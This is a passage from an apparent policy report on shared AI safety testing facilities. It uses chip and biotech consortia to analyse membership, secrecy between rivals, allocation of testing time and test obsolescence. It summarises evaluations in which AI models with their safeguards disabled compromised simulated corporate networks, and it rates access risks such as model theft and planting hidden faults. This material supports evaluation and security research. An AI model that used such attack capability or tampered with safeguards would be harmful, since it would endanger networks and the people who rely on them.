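Stella did not measure leaks, and bakeries and shoe factories may have few secrets to lose. Productive firms were still more common in dense areas, so they must have had other reasons to be there. Stella also notes that research on French firms found the opposite, that more productive firms gained more from big cities.

### A test for joining

A developer deciding whether to join a shared evaluation facility can compare the cost of joining with the cost of staying out. It gains by joining if

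c + k + p × D < A

Here c is the firm's share of the facility's costs, and k is the cost of coordination, such as staff time and changes to the firm's systems. The chance of a leak in a given year is p and the damage it would do is D, so p × D is the expected yearly loss from leaks. A is the cost of equivalent testing without the facility.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a facility costs $100 million a year, split equally among five developers. Coordination costs each of them another $5 million a year, and the chance of a leak is 5% a year. A leak would cost a follower only $100 million, because its rivals already know most of what it knows. Joining therefore costs the follower $30 million a year: $20 million for its share of the facility, $5 million for coordination and $5 million in expected losses from leaks. Testing alone would cost it $60 million a year, because it would have to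 build a team from scratch, so it joins.

The leader already has testers and could do the same work alone for $40 million. Joining would cost it $75 million in all, including an expected loss of $50 million a year from the risk of a $1 billion leak, so it stays out. The table shows how different rules would affect its decision.

| Rule | Leader's cost of joining ($ million a year) | Leader's cost of staying out ($ million a year) | Decision |
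|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 20 + 5 + 50 = 75 | 40 | Stays out |
| No dues for the leader | 0 + 5 + 50 = 55 | 40 | Stays out |
| Better secrecy, with a 1% chance of a leak | 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 | 40 | Joins |
| Legal duty to join, with a $50 million annual penalty for refusing | 75 | 40 + 50 = 90 | Joins |
| Access worth $50 million a year, for members only | 75 | 40 + 50 = 90 | Joins |

Lower dues would not persuade the leader to join here, because it would refuse even a free place. They matter only when the risk of a leak is fairly low. If the chance of a leak were 2%, joining would cost the leader $45 million with full dues and $35 million with half dues, so the discount would persuade it to join.

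Better secrecy is the only rule in the table that makes the facility itself worth joining. At a 1% chance of a leak, the leader saves $5 million a year by joining, so the facility could charge each member almost that much more a year for security before the leader refused to join.

A legal duty can make the leader join, but it doesn't stop the leaks. Penalty aside, the leader still expects to lose more by joining than by staying out, so it has a reason to do the minimum, perhaps by submitting an older model or sending inexperienced staff. A law would have to specify which models developers must submit and when.

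Reserving benefits for members makes staying out less attractive. A government could, for example, buy AI systems only from developers that use the facility, or offer its classified expertise only there. This would fail if developers could get the same benefits elsewhere, as they now can through their separate agreements with CAISI. It also wouldn't reduce the risk of a leak.

One developer's refusal to join can lead others to leave. Suppose that one of the five developers is a close second to the leader, would spend $40 million to test alone, and expects to lose $12 million from leakage if it joins. With five members, joining costs it 20 + 5 + 12 = $37 million, so it joins. If the leader stays out, the remaining four must pay $25 million each. The second developer's cost rises to $42 million, so it leaves too. The last three then pay about $33 million each, which is still cheaper for them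 than testing alone. The facility survives, but it doesn't test the top two developers' models, which are the most capable and could do the most harm.

### The Crolles2 Alliance

Three large chipmakers, STMicroelectronics (ST), Philips and Motorola, shared a research centre at Crolles, near Grenoble, for several years. Singer (2003) reported its opening in *Chip Heavies Open $1.4B R&D Center in France*. The centre had a pilot production line, and some 450 engineers from the three companies were already working on the project. The partners planned to develop several generations of chipmaking technology over five years, from 90 nanometres down to 32. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, was an associate partner.

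The Crolles2 Alliance grew quickly. According to *Crolles2 Alliance Partners Pool Research Efforts in Advanced CMOS Wafer Probing* (2005), the partners had more than 1,000 employees at Crolles by January 2005 and were adding a laboratory for testing and packaging chips. Their agreement ran until December 2007. By then Philips's chip business had become NXP, and Motorola's had become Freescale.

The alliance broke up in just over a week. On 16 January 2007, NXP announced that it would not renew the agreement, and that it would develop its standard manufacturing process with TSMC and concentrate on special features for its own chips. The next day, according to Electronicstalk's *STMicroelectronics looks to share costs at Crolles* (2007), ST said it was talking to other chipmakers about continuing at Crolles from 2008. On 23 January, Freescale joined a research alliance led by IBM. A day later,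 ST's chief executive, Carlo Bozotti, told analysts that the cost of developing a 32-nanometre process had risen so much that ST would bring one in from elsewhere.

ST joined IBM's alliance in July. According to *STMicroelectronics and IBM to Collaborate on Chip Technology* (2007), the companies would develop the core process in New York State, while Crolles would work on specialised versions, such as chips with built-in memory or radio functions.

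Freescale explained why it chose IBM's alliance in Semiconductor Digest's *Freescale places R&D future bet on IBM alliance, not Crolles*. Sumit Sadana, Freescale's head of strategy, said the three partners at Crolles had not agreed to spend as much as IBM's larger group. Freescale also needed silicon-on-insulator technology, which builds high-performance chips on an insulating layer, but neither ST nor NXP had products that required it. Jim Hines, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, estimated that the partners would have had to spend about $600 million to expand the production line and continue to the next generations.

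None of the partners publicly gave leaks as a reason for leaving. Companies may prefer not to discuss their mistrust of one another in public, but what the partners did next also suggests that leaks were not their main concern. Freescale and ST joined IBM's alliance, which included Samsung, Infineon and Chartered, and so shared research with more companies than before. *CEA-LETI as a European model of cooperation in nanoelectronics* (Brillouët, 2007) reproduces a press report that NXP's work with TSMC would draw on NXP's research group at IMEC, a Belgian research centre that many chip companies share. NXP was therefore leaving one shared site to do more work at another.

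In the joining test, c was about to rise and A had fallen. A should therefore stand for a firm's best alternative, which may be another partnership. Costs were rising well beyond Crolles, since Texas Instruments decided in the same month to stop developing its own core process and rely on outside manufacturers. The partners left Crolles once they had better offers, despite the $1.4 billion building and a thousand colleagues there.

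A more favourable interpretation is that the alliance met its goals and expired on schedule. Sadana himself said that it "did meet the goals it set out to accomplish". ST credited it with outstanding results for the 90- and 65-nanometre generations. No partner formally broke the agreement, and New Electronics' *NXP to leave Crolles2 Alliance* reported that NXP would stay through 2007 to finish the 45-nanometre process and manage the transition.

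This reading is right about the work the partners completed, but it doesn't explain why they stopped there. In 2003 and again in 2005, they had planned to reach 32 nanometres. ST wanted to continue and looked for new partners, while Freescale immediately stopped its silicon-on-insulator work at Crolles. All three companies still wanted to share research on later generations, but with other partners. The alliance succeeded as a five-year project but did not become a lasting institution. An AI testing facility would need to last, because developers keep releasing new models.

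### Which AI developers would join

Belderbos and colleagues found adverse selection among firms that sell to the same customers, as the leading AI developers do. These developers also meet Mariotti and colleagues' condition, since their rivals have the skills to use a leaked method. Weaker developers should therefore be keener to join a shared facility than the strongest ones. The comparison is loose, however, because a factory exposes a firm's staff and methods to its neighbours every day, whereas a developer can submit a model for testing without relocating staff.

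The largest developers can already do much of their testing alone. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have used their in-house tests to examine each other's models. They can also turn to METR and to government institutes, which charge them nothing. A younger company with few testers would gain more from a shared facility, although it could use some of the same free services.

Even the leaders cannot run secret or classified tests alone. For these tests, A is very high, or there is no equivalent outside the facility. To attract the leaders, a facility should therefore begin with these tests. If it began with ordinary tests of programming or jailbreaks, it would mostly attract developers that had no such tests of their own.

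The leading developers might also prefer a smaller group. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a standards body, which could become their equivalent of IBM's alliance if it started to run tests. If the members were equally advanced, each could learn as much from the others as it gave away, so the imbalance that Shaver and Flyer describe would shrink. But those members would also be the rivals best able to use leaked information. Such a group might last longer than a broad facility, but someone else would have to test the other developers' models.

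Uncertainty about who will lead could make a broad facility easier to found. A developer that is ahead today may be behind in two years and would then benefit from the facility as a follower. If it cannot predict its future position, it may accept long-term rules that it would reject if it were sure of staying ahead. This is a reason to sign the agreement while no developer has a clear lead.

### Terms that would keep a facility alive

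A facility that depended on members' dues could not let members join and leave as freely as developers do under today's voluntary agreements. In the example above, if one of the five members leaves, everyone else's dues rise by a quarter, and if a second leaves, they rise by another third.

A notice period gives the operator time to find new members or cut costs. NXP gave about eleven months' notice at Crolles, and ST took until July to arrange its move to IBM's alliance. A year therefore seems a reasonable minimum for an AI facility. SEMATECH required two years, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time, and developers may not want to commit for so long.

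Strict exit terms also make firms less willing to join. In the example, the leader with better secrecy saves $5 million a year by joining. If it sees a 10% chance each year that it will want to leave, and would stop using the facility as soon as it gave notice, having to pay one more year of dues would add $2 million a year to its expected costs. Two more years would add $4 million, almost as much as it saves. The facility could start with one year's notice and lengthen it for members that receive something valuable in return, such as a vote on which tests to build.

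Members' terms should also end at different times. At Crolles, one agreement bound all three companies until the same month, so they all had to decide what to do next at the same time. Freescale was probably weighing other offers while NXP was, since it could hardly have arranged its move in the week after NXP's announcement. If two of five members came up for renewal in one year and three in the next, the operator would not risk losing all its income at once.

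Dues alone would not be enough, because a member could keep paying during its notice period while withholding its newest model. The agreement should require the member to submit any model it releases in that time and to let the testers finish work they have begun. NXP's promise to help complete the 45-nanometre process is a precedent for such an orderly exit. The operator should also announce each departure publicly, so customers do not assume a former member's later models have been through the same tests.

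A departing member will want to keep some of what it paid for. Freescale planned to keep using its share of the pilot production line for a time after 2007. An AI developer could similarly keep the testing software it helped fund, but it should not receive new secret tests or further results about other members' models.

Finally, a shared facility needs someone who still wants it after members leave. Crolles stayed open because ST had its own uses for the site. A public body could fill that role at an AI testing facility by paying for the core staff and secure computers, while members' dues covered additional tests. If a leading developer left, the facility would then do less testing but stay open.

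## How rivals' secrets are kept apart

In the joining example, only better secrecy made the facility itself worth joining for the leading developer. Competing firms in other industries have also needed to protect their secrets in joint research, and many did so by paying someone else to do the research.

### What firms agree when they compete

Since 1984, firms planning joint research in the United States have been able to register it with the antitrust authorities, which limits the damages they would pay if a court later found that they had broken antitrust law. In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski studied 142 contracts that firms had filed when they registered. The data covered who did the research, who owned the results and whether staff could move between firms. She sorted 128 of the contracts into five types with a statistical method that groups similar cases.

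| Type of venture | Number | Typical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced research | 56 | A third party does most of the research, and members split the cost equally |
| Licensing | 24 | Members do the research and license each other technology they already own |
| Spillover control | 17 | Each member can veto licences to outsiders |
| Staff exchange | 8 | Researchers move between firms |
| Specialisation | 23 | Each member does its own part and keeps the results |

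The clearest sign in the contracts that members wanted to learn from one another is a provision letting researchers move between firms. Only 19 of the 128 ventures had one, including the eight in the staff exchange group.

Majewski measured rivalry by squaring the share of a venture's members in each industry and adding the squares. A venture with four members scores 1 if they are all in the same industry and 0.25 (4 × 0.25²) if each is in a different one. She estimates that an increase of one standard deviation (0.24) in this score raised the probability that a venture would contract out its research from 47% to nearly 72%. Rivals were also less likely to exchange staff.

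The 72% figure probably overstates the effect of rivalry for a facility with many members, because it appears to leave out a second term in Majewski's equation that reduces the effect as membership grows. With that term included, the effect is strongest in the smallest ventures and disappears between five and seven members, depending on her other controls. Larger ventures also contracted out more often regardless of rivalry. Five AI developers might therefore still hire an outside operator, but perhaps as much because of their number as because they compete.

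Only about 15% of registered ventures filed their contracts. Officials gave Majewski no reason to think these ventures differed from the rest, but she could not confirm that they were typical. Nearly a third of them dealt with pollution, such as car emissions, and seem to have contracted out more often than the others. These pollution ventures are probably the closest in the sample to AI safety testing, since their members often had to meet a public standard as well as sell products.

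The contracts record what firms agreed to, but not their reasons. An outside laboratory prevents leaks between members. It also prevents free riding, because each member pays a fixed share instead of promising to contribute its own research. Majewski suggests both as possible motives, but her data cannot separate them.

Members that contract out work avoid paying for it several times, but in Majewski's view they gain nothing from combining what they know. AI developers would lose a similar benefit. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI valued the scenarios that its own staff had not covered. An outside operator would have to find another way to pass on such ideas.

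Some of the outside laboratories are neutral operators. Majewski lists non-profits that can do this work, such as the Southwest Research Institute and the Electric Power Research Institute. Many of them run several projects at once for different groups of firms, and most on her list date from after the 1984 law.

### Common labs in Grenoble

LETI, the CEA's microelectronics institute in Grenoble, separates rivals by setting up "common labs", each shared with a single firm. Robinson and colleagues mention that Jean Therme won support for special intellectual property rules in these labs, but they do not describe the rules.

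The CEA (2021) has since published its general terms. It owns whatever its researchers produce. A partner can buy the exclusive right to use the results in one field for a fixed period, usually on condition that it uses them. The CEA can license the same results to other firms for other purposes. If the partner's staff contribute to an invention, the CEA and the partner own it jointly. About 15% of the patents that the CEA files each year are jointly owned with partners.

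According to CEA's *Cleanrooms* (2026), more than fifty industrial partners use LETI's cleanrooms under separate contracts, and each collaboration has its own confidentiality terms. The partners include the chipmakers STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Intel, as well as Applied Materials and Lam Research, which compete to sell chipmaking equipment. Evertiq's *Applied Materials and CEA-Leti expand joint lab* (2025) reports that Applied Materials has a joint laboratory with LETI, and Design & Reuse describes a separate research project between LETI and Lam. The two companies can both use LETI without any agreement between them.

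Some partners also have a separate physical space. In October 2025 the CEA and Soitec, which makes materials for chips, started work in a dedicated area inside the shared cleanrooms (CEA, 2026). The area has about thirty pieces of equipment and thirty full-time staff of its own. These staff still need to deal with other cleanroom users, so a purpose-built IT system controls and monitors those contacts. Schneider Electric's joint cyber security laboratory with the CEA also has its own premises and equipment, according to Minatec's *Cybersecurity* (2022).

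These descriptions come mostly from the CEA and its partners and give no figures on leaks, but they do show that direct competitors will accept a common operator. Compartments reduce sharing, because a machine reserved for one firm is unavailable to the others. This would matter less in AI testing, where an operator can copy its software for each compartment at almost no cost, though skilled testers would be harder to divide.

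### Shared and private results at IMEC

IMEC, a public research institute in Leuven, Belgium, lets competing firms share some results and keep others private. *IP Models to Orchestrate Innovation Ecosystems* (Leten, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues, 2013) describes how. IMEC designs a research programme on one technology, then signs a separate contract with each company that joins. The companies pay an entrance fee and yearly fees, and can send researchers to work at IMEC. The contracts divide the results into four categories.

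| Category | What it covers | Who can use it | Possible equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Work by IMEC's researchers alone | IMEC owns it, and partners get a licence | The operator's own test methods |
| R1 | Work by IMEC and a partner together | Both own it, and other partners can get a licence if their contracts allow | A way of detecting cheating, developed with one company |
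| R1* | Joint work that a partner wants to keep from certain others | Only partners that the restrictions allow | The failures of one company's model |
| R2 | Extra research that one partner pays for in full | That partner alone | Private tests that one company orders |

IMEC used the R1* category in a programme on low-K materials, which insulate parts of a chip. Several competing equipment suppliers took part, each with its own material. All the partners learned how such materials work in general, but IMEC gave the performance data for each material only to the supplier that owned it. An AI testing facility could similarly tell all its members that a certain kind of test gives misleading results, but tell only a model's developer how that model failed.

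Leten and colleagues call IMEC a "non-player orchestrator" because it does not sell products in its partners' markets, and they argue that this makes companies more open with it about their plans. Two of the five authors worked for IMEC, and the paper's evidence comes from IMEC's documents and managers, so the partners' own opinions are missing. But many firms evidently found the terms worth paying for. By 2013, 587 companies had joined at least one programme, and public grants had fallen from more than 90% of IMEC's revenue in 1984 to 15% in 2011.

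IMEC's approach is less suited to work close to market. Its shared programmes cover technology three to eight years away from use. When technology is two to three years away, IMEC works with one partner at a time. An unreleased AI model may be only weeks from sale, so nearly everything a tester learns about it would belong in the private categories. Knowledge about how to test could still be shared.

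IMEC also keeps rights to most of the shared results and uses them to start new programmes. An AI testing facility that did this without limits would build up a record of every member's weaknesses. Its contracts would need to let it reuse only what it learned about tests, not about particular models.

### Secrets on both sides of an AI test

IMEC's partners mainly need protection from one another. In AI testing, the tester and the developer also have secrets to keep from each other.

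Developers want to protect their models' weights, training methods and unannounced abilities, but testers may need to see much of this. When AISI tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models with no safeguards and access to internal monitoring systems, according to CyberScoop. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading companies train their models.

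Testers also need to keep the contents of their tests secret from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect testers' secrets particularly badly. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the usual choice. Either the testers send the developer their questions, which it might read, or the developer gives the testers its model weights, which they might leak.

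A secure enclave could avoid this choice, because neither side would see the other's data. In 2024 OpenMined, which makes privacy software, tried the idea with AISI and Anthropic, using an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, so neither side risked a real secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with one of its Gemini models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the pilot as the first such test in which both sides protected real confidential material.

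The pilot is a substantial advance, but it used Google's own cloud service. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that its material stays private, though testers or rival developers might still prefer a computer that no AI developer owns. The parties also still need a contract to decide who may read the answers and scores afterwards, because an enclave cannot do that.

### RUSI's access-risk matrix

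The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has set out what a developer risks with each kind of access. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including AI engineers, testers and cyber security specialists. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and experts reviewed their drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project, which covers private and independent testers of closed models (those whose weights are not public) but not government testers.

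Hurel and colleagues use three levels from Charnock and colleagues, ordered from least to most access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives testers some information from inside the model and may let them train it further on their own data. White-box access gives them the weights, the training data, and the company's records of how it designed and tested the model.

The matrix then rates more specific kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without the access, a medium rating means the access helps an attacker noticeably, and a low rating means it helps only indirectly. Three of the risks matter most between commercial rivals.

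| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Working out how to build a similar one | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | Low |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Medium | High |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High |
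| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. A rival, however, would usually gain more from reading a model than from changing it. Evaluation results rate higher than prompts and answers on two of the three risks in the table, because they reveal what a model can do and where its developer's work is heading. A shared facility would therefore have to guard its old evaluation reports as carefully as the models.

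The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and public incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative". In one of their examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Their main safeguards apply at different times:

- **Before a test:** the developer limits access to what the test requires, and the parties vet the testers.
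- **During it:** testers log in with more than a password and work in an enclave or another environment from which they cannot export files. The parties record and review each session.
- **After it:** logins expire automatically, and the contract requires testers to destroy the data.

Contracts should also require testers to report any breach and forbid them from collecting a model's answers to train a copy of it (distillation).

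The matrix covers only some of the risks in a shared facility. It rates the risks of letting testers in, but not the risk that a developer will read the test questions. It lists competitors as possible attackers, but no column covers one client's secrets reaching another through a tester who works for both. Hurel and colleagues also make the developer responsible for every technical safeguard. In a shared facility, the operator would run many of the computers, so it would have to take over much of this work and let each developer inspect it.

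### Two rivals in the same week

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each want to know how well their unreleased model can attack computer networks. They book the same secret test in the same week. In a member-run laboratory, the members lend the testers, just as SEMATECH's members lent more than half of its technical staff. A neutral operator employs its own testers and gives each developer a separate team. The table shows what happens to A's model, and the same rules apply to B's.

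| Who may see | Member-run laboratory | Neutral operator |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | Testers on loan from A or its rivals | The operator's team for A |
| The secret test | Testers on loan from the members | The operator's test writers and both its teams |
| The logs of A's runs | Testers on loan from A or its rivals | The team for A, while A gets a version without the secret questions |
| A's result | Probably every member, since all of them paid | A, the operator and anyone the contract names |

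A member-run laboratory cannot fix this by assigning its testers more carefully. If a member's own employees test its model, that member learns the secret questions and can train its next model on them. If any other member's employees test it, a competitor learns what the model can do. The members could hire permanent staff who work for none of them, but the laboratory would then be a neutral operator in most respects.

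The logs are the hardest thing to divide because they record the tester's questions alongside the model's answers. Suppose A's model breaks into the simulated network by a route nobody had foreseen. The log now contains evidence of both a new ability of the model and a weakness in the test. A needs enough detail to improve its safeguards. The operator can describe the failure in general terms, which protects the test, or give A the exact questions, which would help A more but mean the operator has to stop using them and write new ones.

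The two teams also need a way to correct mistakes. If the team for A finds a fault in the test, B's result won't be comparable unless B's team knows about it. The team for A should report the fault to the test writers, who can correct it for both teams without revealing how A's model behaved. Whoever compares the scores has to see both, but doesn't need the logs. A's booking is also sensitive, because B would learn from it that A has a new model nearly ready. The operator could use codenames for models, as METR does.

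Secrets can leak even from a neutral operator, because its staff know those of several companies. The Star reports that AISI pays staff below its most senior level up to £145,000 a year, and that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some may accept such an offer later. A shared facility should make its testers wait before they join a competitor of any company whose model they have tested. It also needs rules on investments. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and had to take steps to avoid a conflict of interest.

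### Whether AI developers behave as predicted

The consortium contracts, LETI and IMEC suggest that rival AI developers will prefer a neutral operator that deals with each of them separately. Most existing arrangements fit this prediction. CAISI, AISI and METR do not sell AI models, and each makes its own agreements with developers. AISI, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards, as its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains. NIST, another neutral operator, keeps the data in its AITE programme secret from the companies whose models it scores.

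Developers share much less when they deal with each other directly, whether in OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models or in the Frontier Model Forum. Neither arrangement gives a rival access to an unreleased model.

Some of this fit may be coincidence. Governments set up CAISI and AISI for their own purposes, including national security, and would probably have made separate agreements whatever the companies preferred. Developers pay these institutes nothing, so their cooperation does not show what they would choose if they had to pay. METR is better evidence because four rivals chose to let it examine their internal models.

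The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could provide a clearer test. The prediction would be wrong if the body examined unreleased models with staff on loan from its members, and would hold if it hired an outside laboratory or left the testing to existing evaluators.

Existing arrangements are much better at separating rivals than at helping them learn from one another. A shared facility could improve on this by adopting IMEC's shared categories and telling all its members about common types of failure without naming the models. This would require more than two members, because if only A and B took part, each would know that any failure its own model had not shown came from the other's.

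## How time, fees and renewal are decided

A neutral operator can keep rivals' secrets apart by giving each developer its own team, but a tester who is working on one company's model cannot work on another's at the same time. Any shared laboratory has this problem, whoever owns it. At Minatec, which no single organisation owns, an hour that one group spends at a microscope is unavailable to every other group, and an unused hour cannot be saved for later.

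AI testing is limited mostly by the time of the experts who set up the runs and check the results, because they cannot be copied as a test network can. AISI probably ran several copies of the Zero Energy network at once, since GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on it would have taken 185 hours one after another at their median length, nearly twice the 96 hours in AISI's four days of testing.

### Quotas, boards and services in nanotechnology

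Robinson and colleagues report that MESA+ set a quota, renting 33% of its cleanroom time to companies and giving small companies the same share of its equipment for analysing materials. This caused tension with the university's researchers, who had less time for their own work, and MESA+'s duties to the national NanoLab made the shortage worse. Robinson and colleagues give no waiting times, so it is unclear whether the quota was too large or the cleanroom too small.

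A fixed share of laboratory time helps small companies plan production around a facility they could never afford to build. But the share doesn't change according to who needs the time most in a given week.

NanoLab's board of five participants, including Philips, decided its fees and investments. The members knew the work well, but each had a reason to want low fees and equipment that suited its own projects. A board of AI developers would have the same conflict of interest. Its largest members could, for example, vote for a testing calendar that fitted their own release dates.

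Minatec planned a service model, in which its own staff would make and analyse samples for customers. Companies at MESA+ instead rented the cleanroom and produced their chips there. The service model lets the operator group similar jobs and keep its machines busy, but customers lose some control over how the work is done. AI testing has to follow this model whenever the tests must stay secret from developers.

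*Le rôle des dynamiques d'organisation dans les sciences* (Hubert, 2011) describes a fourth arrangement, at a shared facility for analysing materials on a French nanotechnology campus. The facility's experts and the applicants jointly assessed each project's technical, legal and financial risks. The facility kept the riskier projects, which needed new skills or new uses of the instruments. It passed routine work to a private firm on the same campus. The firm used the same instruments at night, after the public researchers had gone home.

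An AI facility could copy the night shift by leaving repeat tests of slightly updated models to contractors or automated software, so its experts could concentrate on new models. It should be more careful about copying the preference for novelty. The French facility's managers wanted other scientists to recognise their work as research in its own right, but a scientifically dull test may still matter a great deal to the public.

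### Why some platforms stood half empty

French governments asked shared platforms in the life sciences both to produce knowledge and to pass technology to industry. Aggeri, Le Masson and colleagues (2007), in *Les plates-formes technologiques dans les sciences de la vie*, studied six platforms and found that performance was uneven and fell far short of early expectations. Equipment at some of them quickly became obsolete. Drawing on three models of organisation and governance, they concluded that to succeed, a platform needs engineers who can absorb fast-changing technology and rules at several levels of government and management that keep its work aligned with its users' research programmes.

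*Modèle d'activité dans l'instrumentation en biotechnologies* (Genet, Mangematin and colleagues, 2007) gives more detail from the same research project. It starts from three types of platform that Peerbaye and Mangematin had described.

| Type | Who gets access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Projects that scientists select on merit | The public funder, since access is free |
| Private | Any university or company that buys the service | The customer |
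| Hybrid | Customers of a commercial service built on academic skills | The customer, with different prices for universities and companies |

A platform's type was a poor predictor of how well it worked. The Pasteur Institute's public imaging platform served 200 to 300 researchers with two engineers. Eurogentec, a private Belgian company that makes DNA and proteins to order, used its equipment at nearly full capacity. Both treated service as their main job and worked with users and equipment makers to improve it.

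Two public platforms for DNA chips, in Évry and Marseille, used only about 40% of their capacity. Both still required at least some applicants to submit projects for selection. Their staff also put their own research first, and competing technologies, including one from the American company Affymetrix, overtook theirs. The selection process may have put users off, or users may have preferred the better technology. Six cases chosen for their variety are not enough to determine which mattered more.

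Empty hours are not always a failure, however. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one team does one test at a time, requests arrive at random and tests vary in length. If ρ is the share of the time that the team is busy, then

average wait = average length of a test × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If a test takes a week on average, developers wait about five days when the team is busy 40% of the time, four weeks at 80% and 19 weeks at 95%. Eurogentec could run near full capacity and still deliver short strands of DNA worldwide within 48 hours, probably because the orders were small and routine. An AI facility that has to finish tests before a release date would need to keep some of its testers' time free.

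Companies can also gain more from time on a platform than the results it produces. Peerbaye and Mangematin's *Sharing research facilities* treats access to large public facilities as a way of transferring technology to industry, and notes that the first biotechnology firms started inside universities partly to use their unique equipment. The MESA+ quota probably worked this way for the university's spin-offs. A young AI company might likewise learn how to test models by working with a facility's experts, so the rule for allocating time would also affect which companies improved fastest.

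### One week with three developers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a facility has three testers who each work 40 hours a week, which makes 120 hours in all. Three developers ask for 180 hours between them:

- **A** is the richest. It wants 80 hours to test a minor update and would pay up to $1,500 an hour.
- **B** plans to release a new model at the end of the week, and its own tests suggest a jump in hacking ability. It wants 60 hours and would pay up to $1,000 an hour.
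- **C** is a small company whose model no outsider has tested. It wants 40 hours and would pay up to $400 an hour.

C booked first, then A, then B. The table shows how many hours each would get under four rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | Who gains most | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quota | 40 | 40 | 40 | C, which gets all it wants | Register a subsidiary as a separate member |
| Highest price | 80 | 40 | 0 | A, the richest | Buy hours to delay a rival |
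| Queue | 80 | 0 | 40 | A and C, which booked early | Book before the model is ready |
| Highest risk | 20 | 60 | 40 | B, and people its model might harm | Exaggerate the danger or the urgency |

A queue gives no priority to the only developer about to release a model, even though queuing looks fair. This does little harm in NIST's AITE programme, where the task is to analyse images, but it could be a serious mistake when testing a model that might help criminals break into computer networks.

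Auctioning hours gives them to whoever values them most, but a developer's valuation leaves out most of the benefit to everyone else. An auction also lets A delay B's testing by outbidding it. B will pay at most $1,000 an hour, so A could take B's 40 hours for about $40,000. If B would not release its model untested, A would gain whenever delaying B by a week was worth more than $40,000 to A.

Under the quota, B gets two-thirds of the hours it wants, but a test cut to that length may be much less than two-thirds as useful. Cutting a test short to save experts' time could underestimate a model's abilities, just as too small a computing budget can. B might get a reassuring result only because the testers ran out of time. A quota also wastes hours in quiet weeks unless members can lend them to one another.

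Ranking by risk serves the public best here, but the operator needs to know each model's risk before testing it. Developers have much of that information and could exaggerate the risk to get in sooner, or play it down to avoid an unwanted test. Screening each model for five hours would make this harder, but would take 15 of the week's 120 hours. Ranking by risk could also drive A away, since a member that regularly came last would get little for its dues.

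Combining rules would avoid some of these problems. The operator could reserve 60 hours a week for urgent, high-risk models and allocate the rest by queue. B would then get 60 hours, C 40 and A 20, the same as under the risk rule, but the operator would only have to decide whether B qualified, rather than rank everyone. If no model qualified by a set day, the reserved hours would go back to the queue. Developers would be less likely to book too early if they lost a deposit when their model was not ready.

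The operator can also fit more testing into the available hours. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends a series of test runs once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves computing power and leaves fewer records for experts to check.

### How quickly a test wears out

A facility also has to replace its tests, and AISI's cyber ranges show how soon this can become necessary. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon fail to tell the best models apart. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of the model doubled its success rate. It also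 solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that models had solved the hardest of them too.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First solution reported | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, for a fictional company doing sensitive research |
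| Way in | A planted chain of 32 steps | None planted |
| Defences during the attack | None | Automatic protection on individual computers, but no people or AI responding |
| Result | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the conditions described in AISI's technical report. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details. AISI gave the model only an objective, which was to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

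Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers. But AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

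According to AISI's report, GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429. Constantin adds that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The two results came less than eight months apart. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it takes a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

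These figures give a rough idea of how long a new test will last. Let d be the doubling time in months and b the months needed to build the test. Let m be the test's difficulty when building starts, as a multiple of the longest task that models can then complete. The test's useful life after it opens is

L = d × log₂(m) − b

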